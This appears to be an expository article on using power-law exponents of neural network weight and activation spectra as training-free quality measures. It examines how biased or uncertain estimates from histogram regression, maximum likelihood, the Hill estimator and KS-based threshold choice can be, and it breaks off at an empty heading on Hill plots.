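# Power-law exponents as training-free measures of neural network quality, and how reliable their estimates are

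## Power laws, spectra and exponents in neural networks

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, which training adjusts, and usually passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. People normally measure the quality of a finished network by running it on new examples and counting the mistakes. A line of research that avoids this test took shape around 2018, when Martin and Mahoney examined the weights of well-known image models in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). The analyst takes the eigenvalues of a matrix from inside the network, fits a curve called a power law to the largest of them, and judges the network's quality by the curve's exponent. Such a measure is a training-free diagnostic, meaning that anyone with the finished model can compute it without further training or labelled data.

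Power-law exponents are attractive as measures of model quality because they can be computed from the weights, without the training data. Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, point out that computations over a very large training set may be infeasible, and that developers often do not disclose the set. They take it as established that the eigenvalues of the weights can strongly predict model quality, and try to explain why. Zhang, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, computed exponents for up to 499 language models and used them as a proxy for broad performance trends. However, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026), in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, conclude that these measures are unrelated to performance or training.

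Whether to trust a single number computed from a model's eigenvalues depends partly on definitions, because papers in this field use the same symbol for different exponents and the same word for different kinds of quality.

### Power laws and heavy tails

A quantity x follows a power law if its probability density falls as a fixed power of x, p(x) ∝ x^(−α). Few real quantities do this over their whole range, so the usual definition applies only above a threshold x_min. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data*, write it in full as

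p(x) = ((α − 1)/x_min) · (x/x_min)^(−α), for x ≥ x_min and α > 1.

With α = 2, the density drops to a quarter each time x doubles, whether x goes from 1 to 2 or from 1,000 to 2,000. In the tail of a bell curve, each doubling reduces the density by a larger factor than the last, and very large values practically never occur.

A distribution has a heavy tail if very large values remain reasonably common. Clauset and colleagues contrast the heights of American men, which cluster near 180 cm, with the populations of American towns. The average town had 8,226 inhabitants in the 2000 census, but that average is of little use because New York is larger by several orders of magnitude. A power law is only one kind of heavy tail. The log-normal distribution, which *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) treats as the main alternative to a power law for city sizes, can look much like one over a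 limited range, though its slope on logarithmic axes keeps steepening. Researchers who study neural networks use "heavy-tailed" even more loosely. A finite matrix has a largest eigenvalue, where the tail of its spectrum must end, so Martin and Mahoney describe spectra as heavy-tailed "but with finite support".

### Two spectra from one layer

An eigenvector of a square matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning, and the eigenvalue is the factor by which it does so. Weight matrices are often not square, so analysts work with WᵀW, which always is. For example, if a layer W has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), then WᵀW has rows (5, 4) and (4, 5). It multiplies the direction (1, 1) by 9 and the direction (1, −1) by 1, so its eigenvalues are 9 and 1. Their square roots, 3 and 1, are the singular values of W, the factors by which the layer stretches inputs in those two directions.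 The eigenvalues of WᵀW form the layer's weight spectrum, which can be computed from the weights without any data.

The activation spectrum describes the layer's outputs. If this layer receives the four inputs (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and we leave out the nonlinear function for simplicity, the outputs are (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Their covariance matrix, which records how much each output varies and how the outputs vary together, again has rows (5, 4) and (4, 5), so its eigenvalues are 9 and 1. Tripling the last two inputs changes the outputs to (3, 3), (−3, −3), (3, −3) and (−3, 3). The covariance matrix then has eigenvalues 9 and 9, so the activation spectrum is flat even though the weights are the same.

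An activation spectrum therefore depends on both the layer and the set of inputs, but computing it doesn't require labels. Ghosh, Mondal and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Power laws in Deep Representation Learning*, computed it for image networks and proposed using it when labels are scarce. Liu, Paquette and Sous (2026), in *Spectral Lens*, computed it for language models on a fixed pool of held-out text.

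Two eigenvalues are too few to form a meaningful tail. A layer with 512 by 512 weights has 512 eigenvalues, and the analyst fits the power law to part of them, called the tail window.

### One exponent under several conventions

Studies of weight spectra mostly report the density exponent α defined above. Studies of activation spectra mostly sort the eigenvalues from largest to smallest and fit λ_k ∝ k^(−s), where k is the rank and s is the rank exponent. Both Ghosh and colleagues and Liu and colleagues write s as α.

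The two are easy to connect. Integrating the density shows that the share of values above λ is (λ/x_min)^(−(α−1)). If the tail holds n eigenvalues, the one with rank k has about k values at or above it, so

k ≈ n · (λ_k/x_min)^(−(α−1)).

Solving for λ_k gives λ_k ∝ k^(−1/(α−1)). Hence s = 1/(α − 1), or

α = 1 + 1/s.

*Zipf's Law Leads to Heaps' Law* (2010) derives the same formula by counting the data points between two neighbouring ranks. The formula holds because a rank plot is another way of plotting the cumulative distribution, as *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* explains, and a cumulative distribution falls less steeply than the density.

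Suppose the eigenvalues are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, so s = 1. Ten of them are at least 1/10 and twenty are at least 1/20. Halving the threshold doubles the count, so the cumulative exponent is 1 and the density exponent is α = 2.

Under the formula, a heavier tail means a smaller α but a larger s. The same error in s also changes α more when s is small. A change in s from 0.20 to 0.25 moves α from 6 to 5, while a change from 1.00 to 1.05 moves it only from 2 to about 1.95. The formula holds only for a true power law. If the tail is log-normal, a density fit and a rank fit to the same eigenvalues may not satisfy it, because the tail has no single exponent.

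Some authors fit singular values instead of eigenvalues. If the density of the singular values ν falls as ν^(−p), the share of singular values above ν falls as ν^(−(p−1)). Since λ = ν², the share of eigenvalues above λ falls as λ^(−(p−1)/2), so α − 1 = (p − 1)/2 and α = (p + 1)/2. An exponent of 3 for singular values therefore corresponds to an exponent of 2 for eigenvalues.

Other papers report α − 1 but call it α. This is the normal convention for the Pareto distribution, a power law above a threshold, whose exponent describes the cumulative share. Hadfield (2026), in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks*, uses both conventions and warns that the exponent is larger by exactly 1 under the one for weight spectra. Mason-Williams and colleagues omit the leading "1 +" that Clauset and colleagues include in their estimator, so the printed formula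 yields α − 1. Their measurements probably still follow the convention for weight spectra, because they come from WeightWatcher, a software tool that fits exponents to those spectra.

| Convention | What falls as a power | Exponent in terms of α | α = 2 | α = 4 | α = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density of eigenvalues | p(λ) ∝ λ^(−α) | α | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Eigenvalues by rank | λ_k ∝ k^(−s) | s = 1/(α − 1) | 1 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
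| Pareto | share above λ | α − 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Density of singular values | p(ν) ∝ ν^(−p) | p = 2α − 1 | 3 | 7 | 11 |

Even after conversion, equal exponents for weights and activations describe different matrices. According to Hadfield, Heavy-Tailed Self-Regularization (HT-SR), Martin and Mahoney's theory of weight spectra, treats a layer as optimally trained at α = 2. In neuroscience, recordings from the visual cortex of mice gave a rank exponent of about 1.04. *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning As Neural Manifold Packing* (2025) reports 1.013 for the features of an image network trained without labels, and interprets the match as a similarity to the brain. These two rank exponents convert to density exponents of 1.96 and 1.99. Their closeness to 2 is not evidence of a common law, because HT-SR concerns the entries of a weight matrix and the recordings concern responses to a set of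 pictures. In the two-by-two example, the same layer had a steep or a flat spectrum depending on the inputs.

### What an untrained layer looks like

Before training, software fills the weight matrices with random numbers. The weight spectrum at this point is known in advance. Take a matrix with N rows and M columns, N at least as large as M, whose entries are independent with mean zero and variance σ². As the matrix grows with its aspect ratio Q = N/M held fixed, the eigenvalues of WᵀW/N approach the Marchenko–Pastur distribution,

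ρ(λ) = (Q/(2πσ²)) · √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / λ, for λ between λ₋ and λ₊,

with edges λ± = σ²(1 ± 1/√Q)². Outside the edges the density is zero. (Dividing by N rescales every eigenvalue and leaves exponents unchanged.)

For a fixed σ², the spread of this spectrum depends only on the matrix's shape. With σ² = 1, a square matrix has eigenvalues between 0 and 4, and a matrix with four times as many rows as columns has them between 0.25 and 2.25. *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias* (Hu, Goel and colleagues, 2025) uses the last layer of a common image network as an example. That layer measures 512 by 100, so if its weights were random with this variance, its eigenvalues would lie between about 0.31 and 2.08. None of these spectra has a power-law tail, because each has a sharp upper edge. Martin and Mahoney estimate that in layers with at least 400 columns, the largest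 eigenvalue exceeds this edge by chance by no more than about 0.02.

Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, checked this on a 512-by-512 layer. Before training, the distribution described the singular values with no free parameters. After training on small photographs, most of the singular values still followed a slightly modified version of it, but a few larger ones lay above its upper edge. Martin and Mahoney found the same pattern in a similar layer, where the edge was near 3.2 and the largest eigenvalue after training was about 7.2. The two groups disagree about how these large values are distributed, since Martin and Mahoney find heavy tails in nearly every large modern network they examined, while Thamm and colleagues find that the large values do not follow a power law in most of theirs.

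The Marchenko–Pastur distribution is the wrong baseline for activations. Paquette, Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model*, prove that when Gaussian inputs have a power-law spectrum, a layer of random weights followed by a polynomial nonlinearity preserves the exponent up to logarithmic factors. In their experiments with small photographs, whose rank exponent was 1.35, every layer of an untrained network stayed close to a power law. An untrained ResNet-20 had exponents between 1.13 and 1.34. A power law in the activations may therefore come from the images, so isolating the effect of training requires a comparison with an untrained network on the same inputs.

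### What "quality" means

Test accuracy is the share of new examples that a model gets right. The generalization gap is the difference between performance on the training data and on new data. A model can have a small gap because it does badly on both. Yang, Theisen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics*, use two models to show why ranking by gap can differ from ranking by test error. For example, suppose one model has a training error of 2% and a test error of 10%, and another has 15% and 18%. The second has a smaller gap, 3 points against 8, but a higher test error. In their experiments on language models, measures that tracked the gap often ranked models with higher test error as better. Martin and Mahoney use "generalization gap" differently, to mean the observation that networks generalize better when trained in small batches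 of examples.

"Well trained" is the most ambiguous of these terms, because some authors define it by the exponent. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) describes models with α between 2 and 4 as well regularised, those below 2 as over-fitted, and layers above 4 as under-trained. Mason-Williams and colleagues give the accepted range as 2 to 6. Hu and colleagues associate a large exponent with under-training, while Zhang and colleagues at one point reverse the labels, apparently by mistake. If a layer is called well trained because it has a good exponent, then the claim that well-trained layers have good exponents is true by definition and gives no information about accuracy.

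A model can have better exponents but a higher loss. *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (2026) compares ordinary language models with a variant that bounds the activations instead of normalising them. At the largest model size, trained on the larger of two data sets, 92.2% of the variant's layers had exponents below 6, compared with 63.6% for the ordinary model, but the variant's loss on held-out text was 27.9% higher.

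### Four claims to keep apart

The statement that an exponent shows a network's quality combines several claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

The most modest claim is that the procedure estimates the exponent accurately. If the eigenvalues came from a power law with α = 3, it would return a value close to 3. Simulated data can settle this, because the true exponent is known.

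A fitted exponent does not show that the spectrum follows a power law, because fitting procedures return one for almost any list of positive numbers. Clauset and colleagues caution that even maximum likelihood estimation, which picks the exponent that makes the observed values most probable, gives no warning when a power law is the wrong model. Mason-Williams and colleagues drew 10,000 random initialisations of a 512-by-512 layer and fitted an exponent to each. A small but non-negligible share of the exponents fell between 2 and 6, the range for good layers, although none of the layers had been trained.

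The third claim, that the exponent correlates with quality, can be true even if the other two are false. An estimate that is too high by the same amount in every model still ranks the models correctly, and a slope fitted to something other than a power law may still reflect how far the largest eigenvalues extend. Yang and colleagues concede that the estimates can be unstable and that it is hard to say which distribution fits best, but they still find the measures useful for ranking language models. Evidence for this claim has to come from collections of models with known test results, and it depends on which models are included.

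The strongest claim is that the exponent causes quality, so changing it would change performance. Correlation does not establish this. When Martin and Mahoney reduced the batch size from 500 to 2 in a small network, the weight spectra went from random-looking to heavy-tailed and accuracy rose, but the smaller batch size may have caused both changes. A test of causation has to change the exponent while holding other things fixed, or change a layer without harming the network and check whether the exponent changes too. Mason-Williams and colleagues use the second approach, replacing trained layers with random ones where this does not harm the network.

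Someone choosing between two downloaded models needs only a reliable correlation between exponents and model quality. The training methods that Hu and colleagues build on need something closer to a causal link. They give larger learning rates to layers with high exponents, so the exponent has to identify layers whose further training would improve the network.

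## Estimating an exponent: log-log regression, maximum likelihood and the Hill estimator

Each of these claims is about an estimated exponent, and the oldest way to estimate one is to measure a slope. Taking logarithms of p(x) ∝ x^(−α) gives

ln p(x) = −α ln x + constant,

so a power law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, and α is its slope with the sign reversed. Clauset and colleagues trace this method to Pareto's work on the distribution of wealth at the end of the nineteenth century. It can give a badly wrong answer even when the data do follow a power law.

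### Fitting a line to a histogram

The analyst divides the range of values into bins of equal width, counts the values in each bin, and plots the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of the bin's position. Least-squares regression then fits the line that minimises the sum of squared vertical distances to the points.

The first problem is that the tail has too few values to fill its bins. Milojević (2010), in *Power-law Distributions in Information Science*, gives the example of 100 authors who have written one paper each. If the numbers fall with an exponent of 2, the expected number of authors with twenty papers is 0.25. The actual count must be a whole number, and it is zero with a probability of 78%, one with a probability of 19% and two with a probability of 2%. Zero has no logarithm, so an empty bin drops out of the regression. If the count is one, the point sits at four times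 its expected height. The remaining tail points are therefore too high on average, which makes the fitted line too shallow. In a simulated sample with a true exponent of 2, Milojević obtained 1.31 from the regression. Its standard error was 0.15, much smaller than the actual error of 0.69. Corral and Deluca (2013), in *Fitting and goodness-of-fit test of non-truncated and truncated power-law distributions*, also identify empty bins as an important source of bias.

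Taking logarithms also makes the noise unequal. *Parameter estimation for power-law distributions by maximum likelihood methods* (Bauke, 2007) shows that if a value has probability p and the sample has N members, the logarithm of the value's observed frequency has a standard deviation of about √((1 − p)/(Np)). With N = 10,000, this is 0.03 for p = 0.1 and 1 for p = 0.0001. Ordinary least squares weights all points equally, and most points on such a plot lie in the tail, so the noisiest data largely determine the slope.

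A cumulative plot, which falls with exponent α − 1, avoids empty bins, but each point on it includes all the values to its right, so a chance excess of large values raises many points together. The usual formula for the standard error of a slope assumes independent errors, and Clauset and colleagues say it typically gives a gross underestimate for cumulative plots. Milojević adds that these plots look misleadingly smooth, because the noise is still there and looks like a real bend in the curve.

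Many analysts check the fit with R², the share of the variation in the points that the line accounts for. A high R² is weak evidence for a power law, because any smooth, steadily falling curve gives one over a limited range. In *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science*, Shalizi generated 10,000 numbers from a log-normal distribution whose logarithms had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3, and kept the 5,112 that were at least 1. They covered more than four orders of magnitude and did not come from a power law, yet a straight line on logarithmic axes had an R² of 0.962. A low R² would count against a power law, but Clauset and colleagues note that low values rarely occur, whatever the true distribution.

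### Simulations with a known exponent

To measure how much these problems matter, Bauke drew 10,000 whole numbers from a power law with an exponent of 2.5, estimated the exponent in five ways, and repeated the experiment 500 times. In *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution*, Goldstein, Morris and Yen ran a similar experiment 50 times with the same exponent and sample size. Both compared the graphical methods with maximum likelihood. The table gives the mean estimate and its standard deviation across repetitions.

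| Method (true exponent 2.5) | Bauke | Goldstein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Line through the raw histogram | 1.597 ± 0.167 | 1.590 ± 0.184 |
| Line through its first five points | – | 2.500 ± 0.045 |
| Line through the cumulative distribution | 2.395 ± 0.304 | – |
| Line through a log-binned histogram | 2.397 ± 0.080 | 1.777 ± 0.038 |
| Line through a log-binned cumulative distribution | 2.544 ± 0.127 | – |
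| Maximum likelihood | 2.500 ± 0.016 | 2.500 ± 0.017 |

Fitting the raw histogram gives an exponent 36% too low, and more repetitions would not help because the error is nearly the same each time. The cumulative fit is close on average, but its estimates are about nineteen times as spread out as those from maximum likelihood. Fitting only the first five points works well because they contain most of the data and leave out the tail, but this is of little use for a weight spectrum, where the aim is to measure the tail.

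Log binning uses bins whose width grows in proportion to the value, so that bins far out in the tail still contain some data. Goldstein and colleagues found that it gave a bias of 29%, but Bauke could not reproduce a bias that large and suspected that the details of the binning were responsible. Clauset and colleagues tested continuous values, which resemble eigenvalues more closely than whole numbers do. With the same true exponent and sample size, log bins gave an estimate of 1.19, even worse than the 1.39 from bins of constant width. Because its bias depends so heavily on the choice of bins, log binning is a poor basis for comparing exponents from different papers.

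Milojević nevertheless defends log binning for data that do not follow a pure power law, using a simulated distribution with an exponent of 2 up to x = 50 and 1.1 beyond it. Noise hid the change of slope in the raw plot, but bins 0.1 wide in log10 x made it visible. A line through the binned points had a slope of 1.49, maximum likelihood gave 1.84, and a line through the unbinned points gave 0.55. The distribution has no single exponent, so neither 1.49 nor 1.84 is correct. The maximum likelihood estimate is close to 2 because most of the values lie below the break, whereas the binned regression gives each range of x similar weight. Milojević therefore recommends using both methods, especially when it is unclear whether the data follow a pure power law.

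This is a reasonable argument for large samples. If a tail window had 50 eigenvalues spread over one factor of ten, Milojević's bins would hold five each on average and far fewer at the upper end, so the problem of empty bins would return. The more general lesson does apply to weight spectra. If the tail is not a power law, different methods summarise different parts of it, and their disagreement is not just noise.

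### Maximum likelihood and the Hill estimator

Maximum likelihood needs no bins. Suppose that n values x₁, …, xₙ lie above a known threshold x_min and are independent draws from a power law. The probability density of the whole sample is the product of the individual densities, and its logarithm is

ln L(α) = n ln(α − 1) − n ln x_min − α Σ ln(x_i/x_min).

The estimate is the α at which this function peaks. Setting its derivative, n/(α − 1) − Σ ln(x_i/x_min), to zero gives

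α̂ = 1 + n / Σ ln(x_i/x_min).

If x follows a power law, ln(x/x_min) follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/(α − 1). The formula therefore estimates α by averaging the observed values of ln(x/x_min), taking the reciprocal and adding 1.

The standard error comes from the sharpness of the peak. The second derivative of ln L is −n/(α − 1)², and a sharply curved peak means that even a small change in α makes the data much less probable. For large n, the variance of the estimate is the inverse of this curvature with the sign reversed, so the standard error is

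(α̂ − 1)/√n.

The estimate is also too high in small samples, by (α − 1)/(n − 1) on average. Clauset and colleagues suggest at least 50 values as a rule of thumb, which keeps this bias to about 1% in their simulations.

The Hill estimator is the same formula with a different way of setting the threshold. The analyst sorts the values from largest to smallest, keeps the top k, and uses the next one down as x_min:

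H = (1/k) · Σ ln(λ_i/λ_(k+1)), summed over i = 1 to k, with α̂ = 1 + 1/H.

Since the rank exponent is s = 1/(α − 1), H is an estimate of s. Thamm and colleagues used this estimator to study weight spectra. The analyst must choose k, just as the other version requires a choice of x_min.

### Ten eigenvalues by hand

Suppose the threshold is 1 and a layer has ten eigenvalues above it: 4.0, 2.7, 2.1, 1.8, 1.6, 1.4, 1.3, 1.2, 1.1 and 1.05. Their natural logarithms are 1.386, 0.993, 0.742, 0.588, 0.470, 0.336, 0.262, 0.182, 0.095 and 0.049, which add up to about 5.10. The estimate is therefore

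α̂ = 1 + 10/5.10 ≈ 2.96,

with a standard error of 1.96/√10 ≈ 0.62. A correction for small samples that Corral and Deluca give, (1 − 1/n)α̂ + 1/n, lowers the estimate to 2.76.

The Hill estimator with k = 9 uses the smallest eigenvalue, 1.05, as the threshold and gives an exponent of 2.95. With k = 3, the threshold is 1.8 and the estimate is 3.21, with a standard error of 1.28. The estimates are close only because the invented eigenvalues follow a power law quite well.

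The formula depends on the eigenvalues only through the sum of their logarithms. Corral and Deluca likewise note that any two samples with the same geometric mean, size and threshold give the same exponent. Ten identical eigenvalues of 1.67 would also give an α̂ of about 2.96, although they do not follow a power law.

With n = 50 and α̂ = 4, the standard error is 3/√50 ≈ 0.42. An approximate 95% interval runs from 3.2 to 4.8, which covers 40% of the range from 2 to 6 that WeightWatcher's users treat as normal. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take 900 eigenvalues in the tail, more than a 512-by-512 layer has in total. With n = 50 and α̂ = 2, the standard error is only 0.14. Because the error grows with the exponent, differences between layers with large exponents are the least reliable.

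### Eigenvalues are not independent draws

The derivation of the standard error assumes that the eigenvalues are independent draws from a distribution. The eigenvalues of a single matrix are not independent, because changing one weight generally changes all of them.

The eigenvalues also tend to be spaced apart. For a symmetric matrix with rows (a, b) and (b, c), the gap between the two eigenvalues is √((a − c)² + 4b²). They are equal only if a = c and b = 0, and random entries rarely come close to meeting both conditions. The earlier example of WᵀW, with rows (5, 4) and (4, 5), meets the first condition but has b = 4, so its eigenvalues are 8 apart.

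In large random matrices, the gap t between neighbours, measured in units of the average gap, closely follows a distribution called the Wigner surmise, with density

(πt/2) · exp(−πt²/4).

Under this formula, the density is zero at t = 0, and only about 0.8% of gaps are smaller than a tenth of the average, compared with 9.5% for independent points. Thamm and colleagues compared the singular values of a trained 512-by-512 layer with the Wigner surmise. A statistical test found no departure from it in that layer or in the layers they tested from AlexNet and VGG, two large image networks, so training had not removed the repulsion.

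Repulsion makes the values more evenly spread than independent draws. If an interval contains 50 independent points on average, the variance of the count is about 50. For eigenvalues of a large random symmetric matrix, the variance is only about 1.2, and it grows only with the logarithm of the interval's length. Thamm and colleagues found the same logarithmic growth in their trained layer.

The maximum likelihood estimate depends on the number of eigenvalues above x_min and the sum of their logarithms. If the eigenvalues were independent draws, the variance of that sum would grow in proportion to their number. *Central limit theorem for linear eigenvalue statistics of random matrices* (2008) proves that for random matrices, the variance of a sum over the eigenvalues stays bounded as the matrix grows if the summed function has a bounded derivative. The logarithm meets this condition above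 a positive threshold. For a fixed threshold, the standard error (α̂ − 1)/√n therefore probably overstates how much the estimate would vary between random matrices of the same kind.

These are weak grounds for using a smaller error than the formula gives. The theorem concerns matrices with independent entries, but training makes the entries depend on one another. Thamm and colleagues' tests pool all the singular values of a layer, most of which belong to the random-looking bulk, so the tests reveal little about the spacing among the few largest. Other kinds of dependence increase the error. Gabaix and Ibragimov (2009), in *Rank-1/2*, simulated time series in which each value partly carries over into the next. With strong carry-over, the standard deviation of an exponent fitted to the 50 largest values rose from 0.185 to 0.520.

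The quoted standard error is only a rough guide to the uncertainty in the exponent. Training the same network several times from different random initializations and comparing the exponents would measure the variation directly. A small spread would show that the procedure is repeatable, but the estimates could still share a bias from a badly chosen threshold or a tail that is not a power law.

### Regressing eigenvalue on rank

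Studies of activation spectra usually plot ln λ_k against ln k and fit a line, whose slope is −s. Unlike the histogram method, this uses exactly one point per eigenvalue, so there are no bins to choose and no empty bins to drop. It therefore avoids the severe bias in the first row of the table. In Clauset and colleagues' experiment on continuous data, the equivalent fit to a rank plot gave 2.487 for a true exponent of 2.5.

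The regression gave a standard error of 0.0003. According to Gabaix and Ibragimov, the true standard error of an exponent fitted this way is about √(2/n) times the exponent of the cumulative distribution. That gives 0.021 here, about seventy times the reported value. As with cumulative plots, the reported error is too small because sorting puts the points in a steadily falling sequence in which neighbours share most of their random error, so they lie close to a line even when its slope is wrong.

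The noise is also unequal here. For 100 independent draws from a power law, the standard deviation of the logarithm is about 1.28s for the largest value and about 0.10s for the fiftieth largest. Least squares does not account for this difference. The largest values are also widely spaced on the ln k axis, so they have extra influence on the slope.

The ten eigenvalues above show both effects. Regressing ln λ_k on ln k gives s = 0.583, or α = 2.71, with an R² of 0.9995 and a reported standard error of 0.005 in s. Gabaix and Ibragimov's formula gives a standard error of 0.26. The contrast is extreme because these invented values lie closer to a line than random draws usually would. If the largest eigenvalue were 8 instead of 4, the maximum likelihood estimate of α would fall from 2.96 to 2.72, and the rank-regression estimate from 2.71 to 2.25.

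Rank regression is also biased in small samples. To reduce this bias, Gabaix and Ibragimov propose subtracting one half from every rank before taking logarithms. In their simulations with 50 values and a true cumulative exponent of 1, the ordinary regression gave 0.924 on average and the corrected one 1.011. For the ten eigenvalues, the correction raises α from 2.71 to 3.15. Three defensible methods thus give estimates of 2.71, 2.96 and 3.15 for the same ten eigenvalues.

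If the values are independent draws from a power law, maximum likelihood is the better choice. The rank regression has a standard error about 1.4 times as large, or 0.60 instead of 0.42 at n = 50 and α = 4. Santos and Cajueiro (2024), in *Why you should also use OLS estimation of tail exponents*, argue that the choice is less clear if only the upper part of the tail follows a power law. They show that, apart from a small-sample correction, maximum likelihood is equivalent to a weighted rank regression. In a sample of 10,000, the lowest fifth of the values receives about 90% of the weight, and those are the values most likely to be in the tail window by mistake. When Santos and Cajueiro simulated a power law above 50 and set the threshold at 5, both methods were biased, but maximum likelihood was more biased.

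They recommend computing both estimates, which takes little computation for weight spectra. The comparison is informative because maximum likelihood is more sensitive to errors at the bottom of the tail window, while rank regression is more sensitive to unusual values at the top. A large gap between the two estimates suggests that the window does not contain a clean power law, although a moderate gap can easily arise by chance with only a few dozen eigenvalues.

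An upper limit on the eigenvalues also biases rank regression. Corral and Deluca point out that when a power law stops at an upper limit, its density is still straight on logarithmic axes but its cumulative distribution is not. With α = 2 and a threshold of 1, 11% of the values exceed 9 if there is no upper limit, but only 1.2% do if the distribution stops at 10. The rank plot therefore flattens towards its top end, where the regression is most sensitive, which makes the fitted s too small and the converted α too large. The standard maximum likelihood formula is also wrong when there is an upper limit, but Corral and Deluca give a version that includes it.

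Treating the eigenvalues of an activation spectrum as random draws is doubtful. The relation λ_k ∝ k^(−s) describes an ordered list of variances, and a covariance matrix computed from unlimited inputs would have fixed eigenvalues with no sampling noise. The regression then describes a curve, but its R² still cannot establish a power law and its standard error has no clear meaning. The relevant uncertainty comes from the number of inputs used to compute the matrix and the range of ranks used in the fit.

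## Choosing where the tail begins and ends

The formulas for α assume that the analyst knows where the power law starts. In a real spectrum the starting point is unknown, and moving it can change the estimated α more than switching from regression to maximum likelihood does.

If x_min is too low, the fit includes values that do not follow the power law, which biases the estimate. If it is too high, the fit discards values that do, and the standard error grows. Clauset and colleagues simulated both mistakes with data that followed a power law with an exponent of 2.5 above 100 and an exponential curve below it. They drew 5,000 samples of 2,500 values each and tried a range of thresholds. The average estimate was accurate at the true threshold and deviated rapidly below it but only slowly above it, so they consider it safer to set x_min slightly too high than too low. In a layer with only a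 few hundred eigenvalues, x_min cannot be raised much before too few remain for a precise estimate.

### Minimising the KS distance

Clauset and colleagues recommend an automatic method based on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance, and WeightWatcher uses it for weight spectra. It works as follows:

1. Take one of the eigenvalues as a candidate for x_min and discard everything below it.
2. Estimate α̂ from the remaining eigenvalues by maximum likelihood.
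3. At each remaining eigenvalue x, compare the observed share of values up to x with the share under the fitted power law, 1 − (x/x_min)^(−(α̂−1)). The largest gap is the KS distance, D.
4. Repeat for every candidate and keep the one with the smallest D.

A threshold below the true one gives a large D because the curve has the wrong shape. A threshold far above it also tends to give a large D, because few values remain and they stray from even the correct curve by chance. The best candidate should lie in between.

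The method needs a lot of data to locate x_min. In simulations that Clauset and colleagues designed to be hard, it worked well when about 1,000 values lay in the power-law part. Their better-known rule of thumb, at least 50 values, applies to estimating α once x_min is known. A 512-by-512 layer has only 512 eigenvalues, so it can't reach 1,000, though a tenth of them would be enough to meet the rule of 50.

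Mason-Williams and colleagues trained 100 copies of a small network from different random starting points and fitted each layer with WeightWatcher. For the four 512-by-512 layers, their reported standard errors for the mean exponent imply a standard deviation in α of 0.34 to 0.39 between copies. For the output layer, which has only ten eigenvalues, the standard deviation was about 8, around a mean of 3.8. An exponent fitted to so few eigenvalues is almost uninformative about the particular network, yet a simple average gives it the same weight as any other layer's exponent.

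The choice of x_min also becomes unstable when several candidates have nearly the same D. A small change in the eigenvalues can then move the minimum from one candidate to another and make α̂ jump. Mason-Williams and colleagues report that they don't find a single clear minimum in practice. When they compared exponents before and after training, requiring at least 50 values in the tail removed some outliers and strengthened the correlation.

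Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, compare a good and a poor choice of x_min for the last fully connected layer of VGG16, a large image network. The best x_min lies near the peak of the eigenvalue distribution on a logarithmic scale. The poor choice is a higher value they picked by hand, at a local minimum of D next to a slight shelf in the distribution, and its fit covers a much smaller part of the spectrum. They call this layer nearly ideal because D has a clear overall minimum and rises gradually beyond it.

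Layers from weaker models were harder to fit. In one, a threshold near the peak was hard to find. In another, the tail was so short that x_min ended up far to the right, and a broad range of thresholds gave similarly poor fits. If this pattern is general, the error in α is largest for poorly trained models, which are the ones a diagnostic is supposed to detect.

Martin and Mahoney also leave layers with α of 8 or more out of a model's average, because they consider such layers either badly fit or close to random. This keeps a few extreme estimates from dominating the average, but it can make a model look better when one of its layers looks worse. Suppose three layers have exponents of 3, 4 and 7.9, which average 4.97. If the last exponent rises to 8.1, that layer is excluded and the average falls to 3.5. Reporting the number of excluded layers next to the average would reveal such cases.

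### One distribution, several exponents

So far x_min has been a real feature of the data that is hard to find. If the tail is log-normal, no correct threshold exists. The density of a log-normal distribution is proportional to

(1/x) · exp(−(ln x − μ)²/(2σ²)),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of ln x. Its slope on logarithmic axes, with the sign reversed, is the local exponent

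1 + (ln x − μ)/σ².

The local exponent rises steadily with x. With μ = 0 and σ = 1.5, it is about 1.9 at x = e² ≈ 7.4 and 2.3 at x = e³ ≈ 20.1. A maximum likelihood fit averages over all values above the threshold, where the curve gets steeper, so it gives a somewhat larger exponent than the local one at the threshold. The table shows the results for 1,000 independent draws from this distribution. The last column gives the KS distance with unlimited data, which comes only from the curve having the wrong shape.

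| x_min | Expected values above it | Local exponent at x_min | Fitted α | Standard error | KS distance from shape alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 1.00 | 1.84 | 0.04 | 0.084 |
| 2.7 | 252 | 1.44 | 2.11 | 0.07 | 0.055 |
| 7.4 | 91 | 1.89 | 2.43 | 0.15 | 0.037 |
| 20.1 | 23 | 2.33 | 2.79 | 0.37 | 0.026 |

The fitted exponent ranges from 1.84 to 2.79 across the four thresholds, and the standard errors at the lower thresholds are far too small to reflect this variation. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* would classify the same spectrum as over-fitted at the lowest threshold and well regularised at the other three.

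The threshold that minimises D depends partly on chance and sample size. Raising the threshold reduces the misfit but leaves fewer values in the tail, so chance adds more to D. It adds a little under 1/√n for n tail values, or at most about 0.04 for 500 values and 0.10 for 91. The two effects roughly cancel across the first three rows, so the minimum could fall at any of these thresholds, depending on the draw. With 100,000 draws, the contribution from chance would be ten times smaller, and the minimum would move towards x = 20, where the fitted exponent is about 2.8. A larger matrix could therefore get a larger exponent even if its eigenvalues came from the same distribution.

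### Reading a Hill plot

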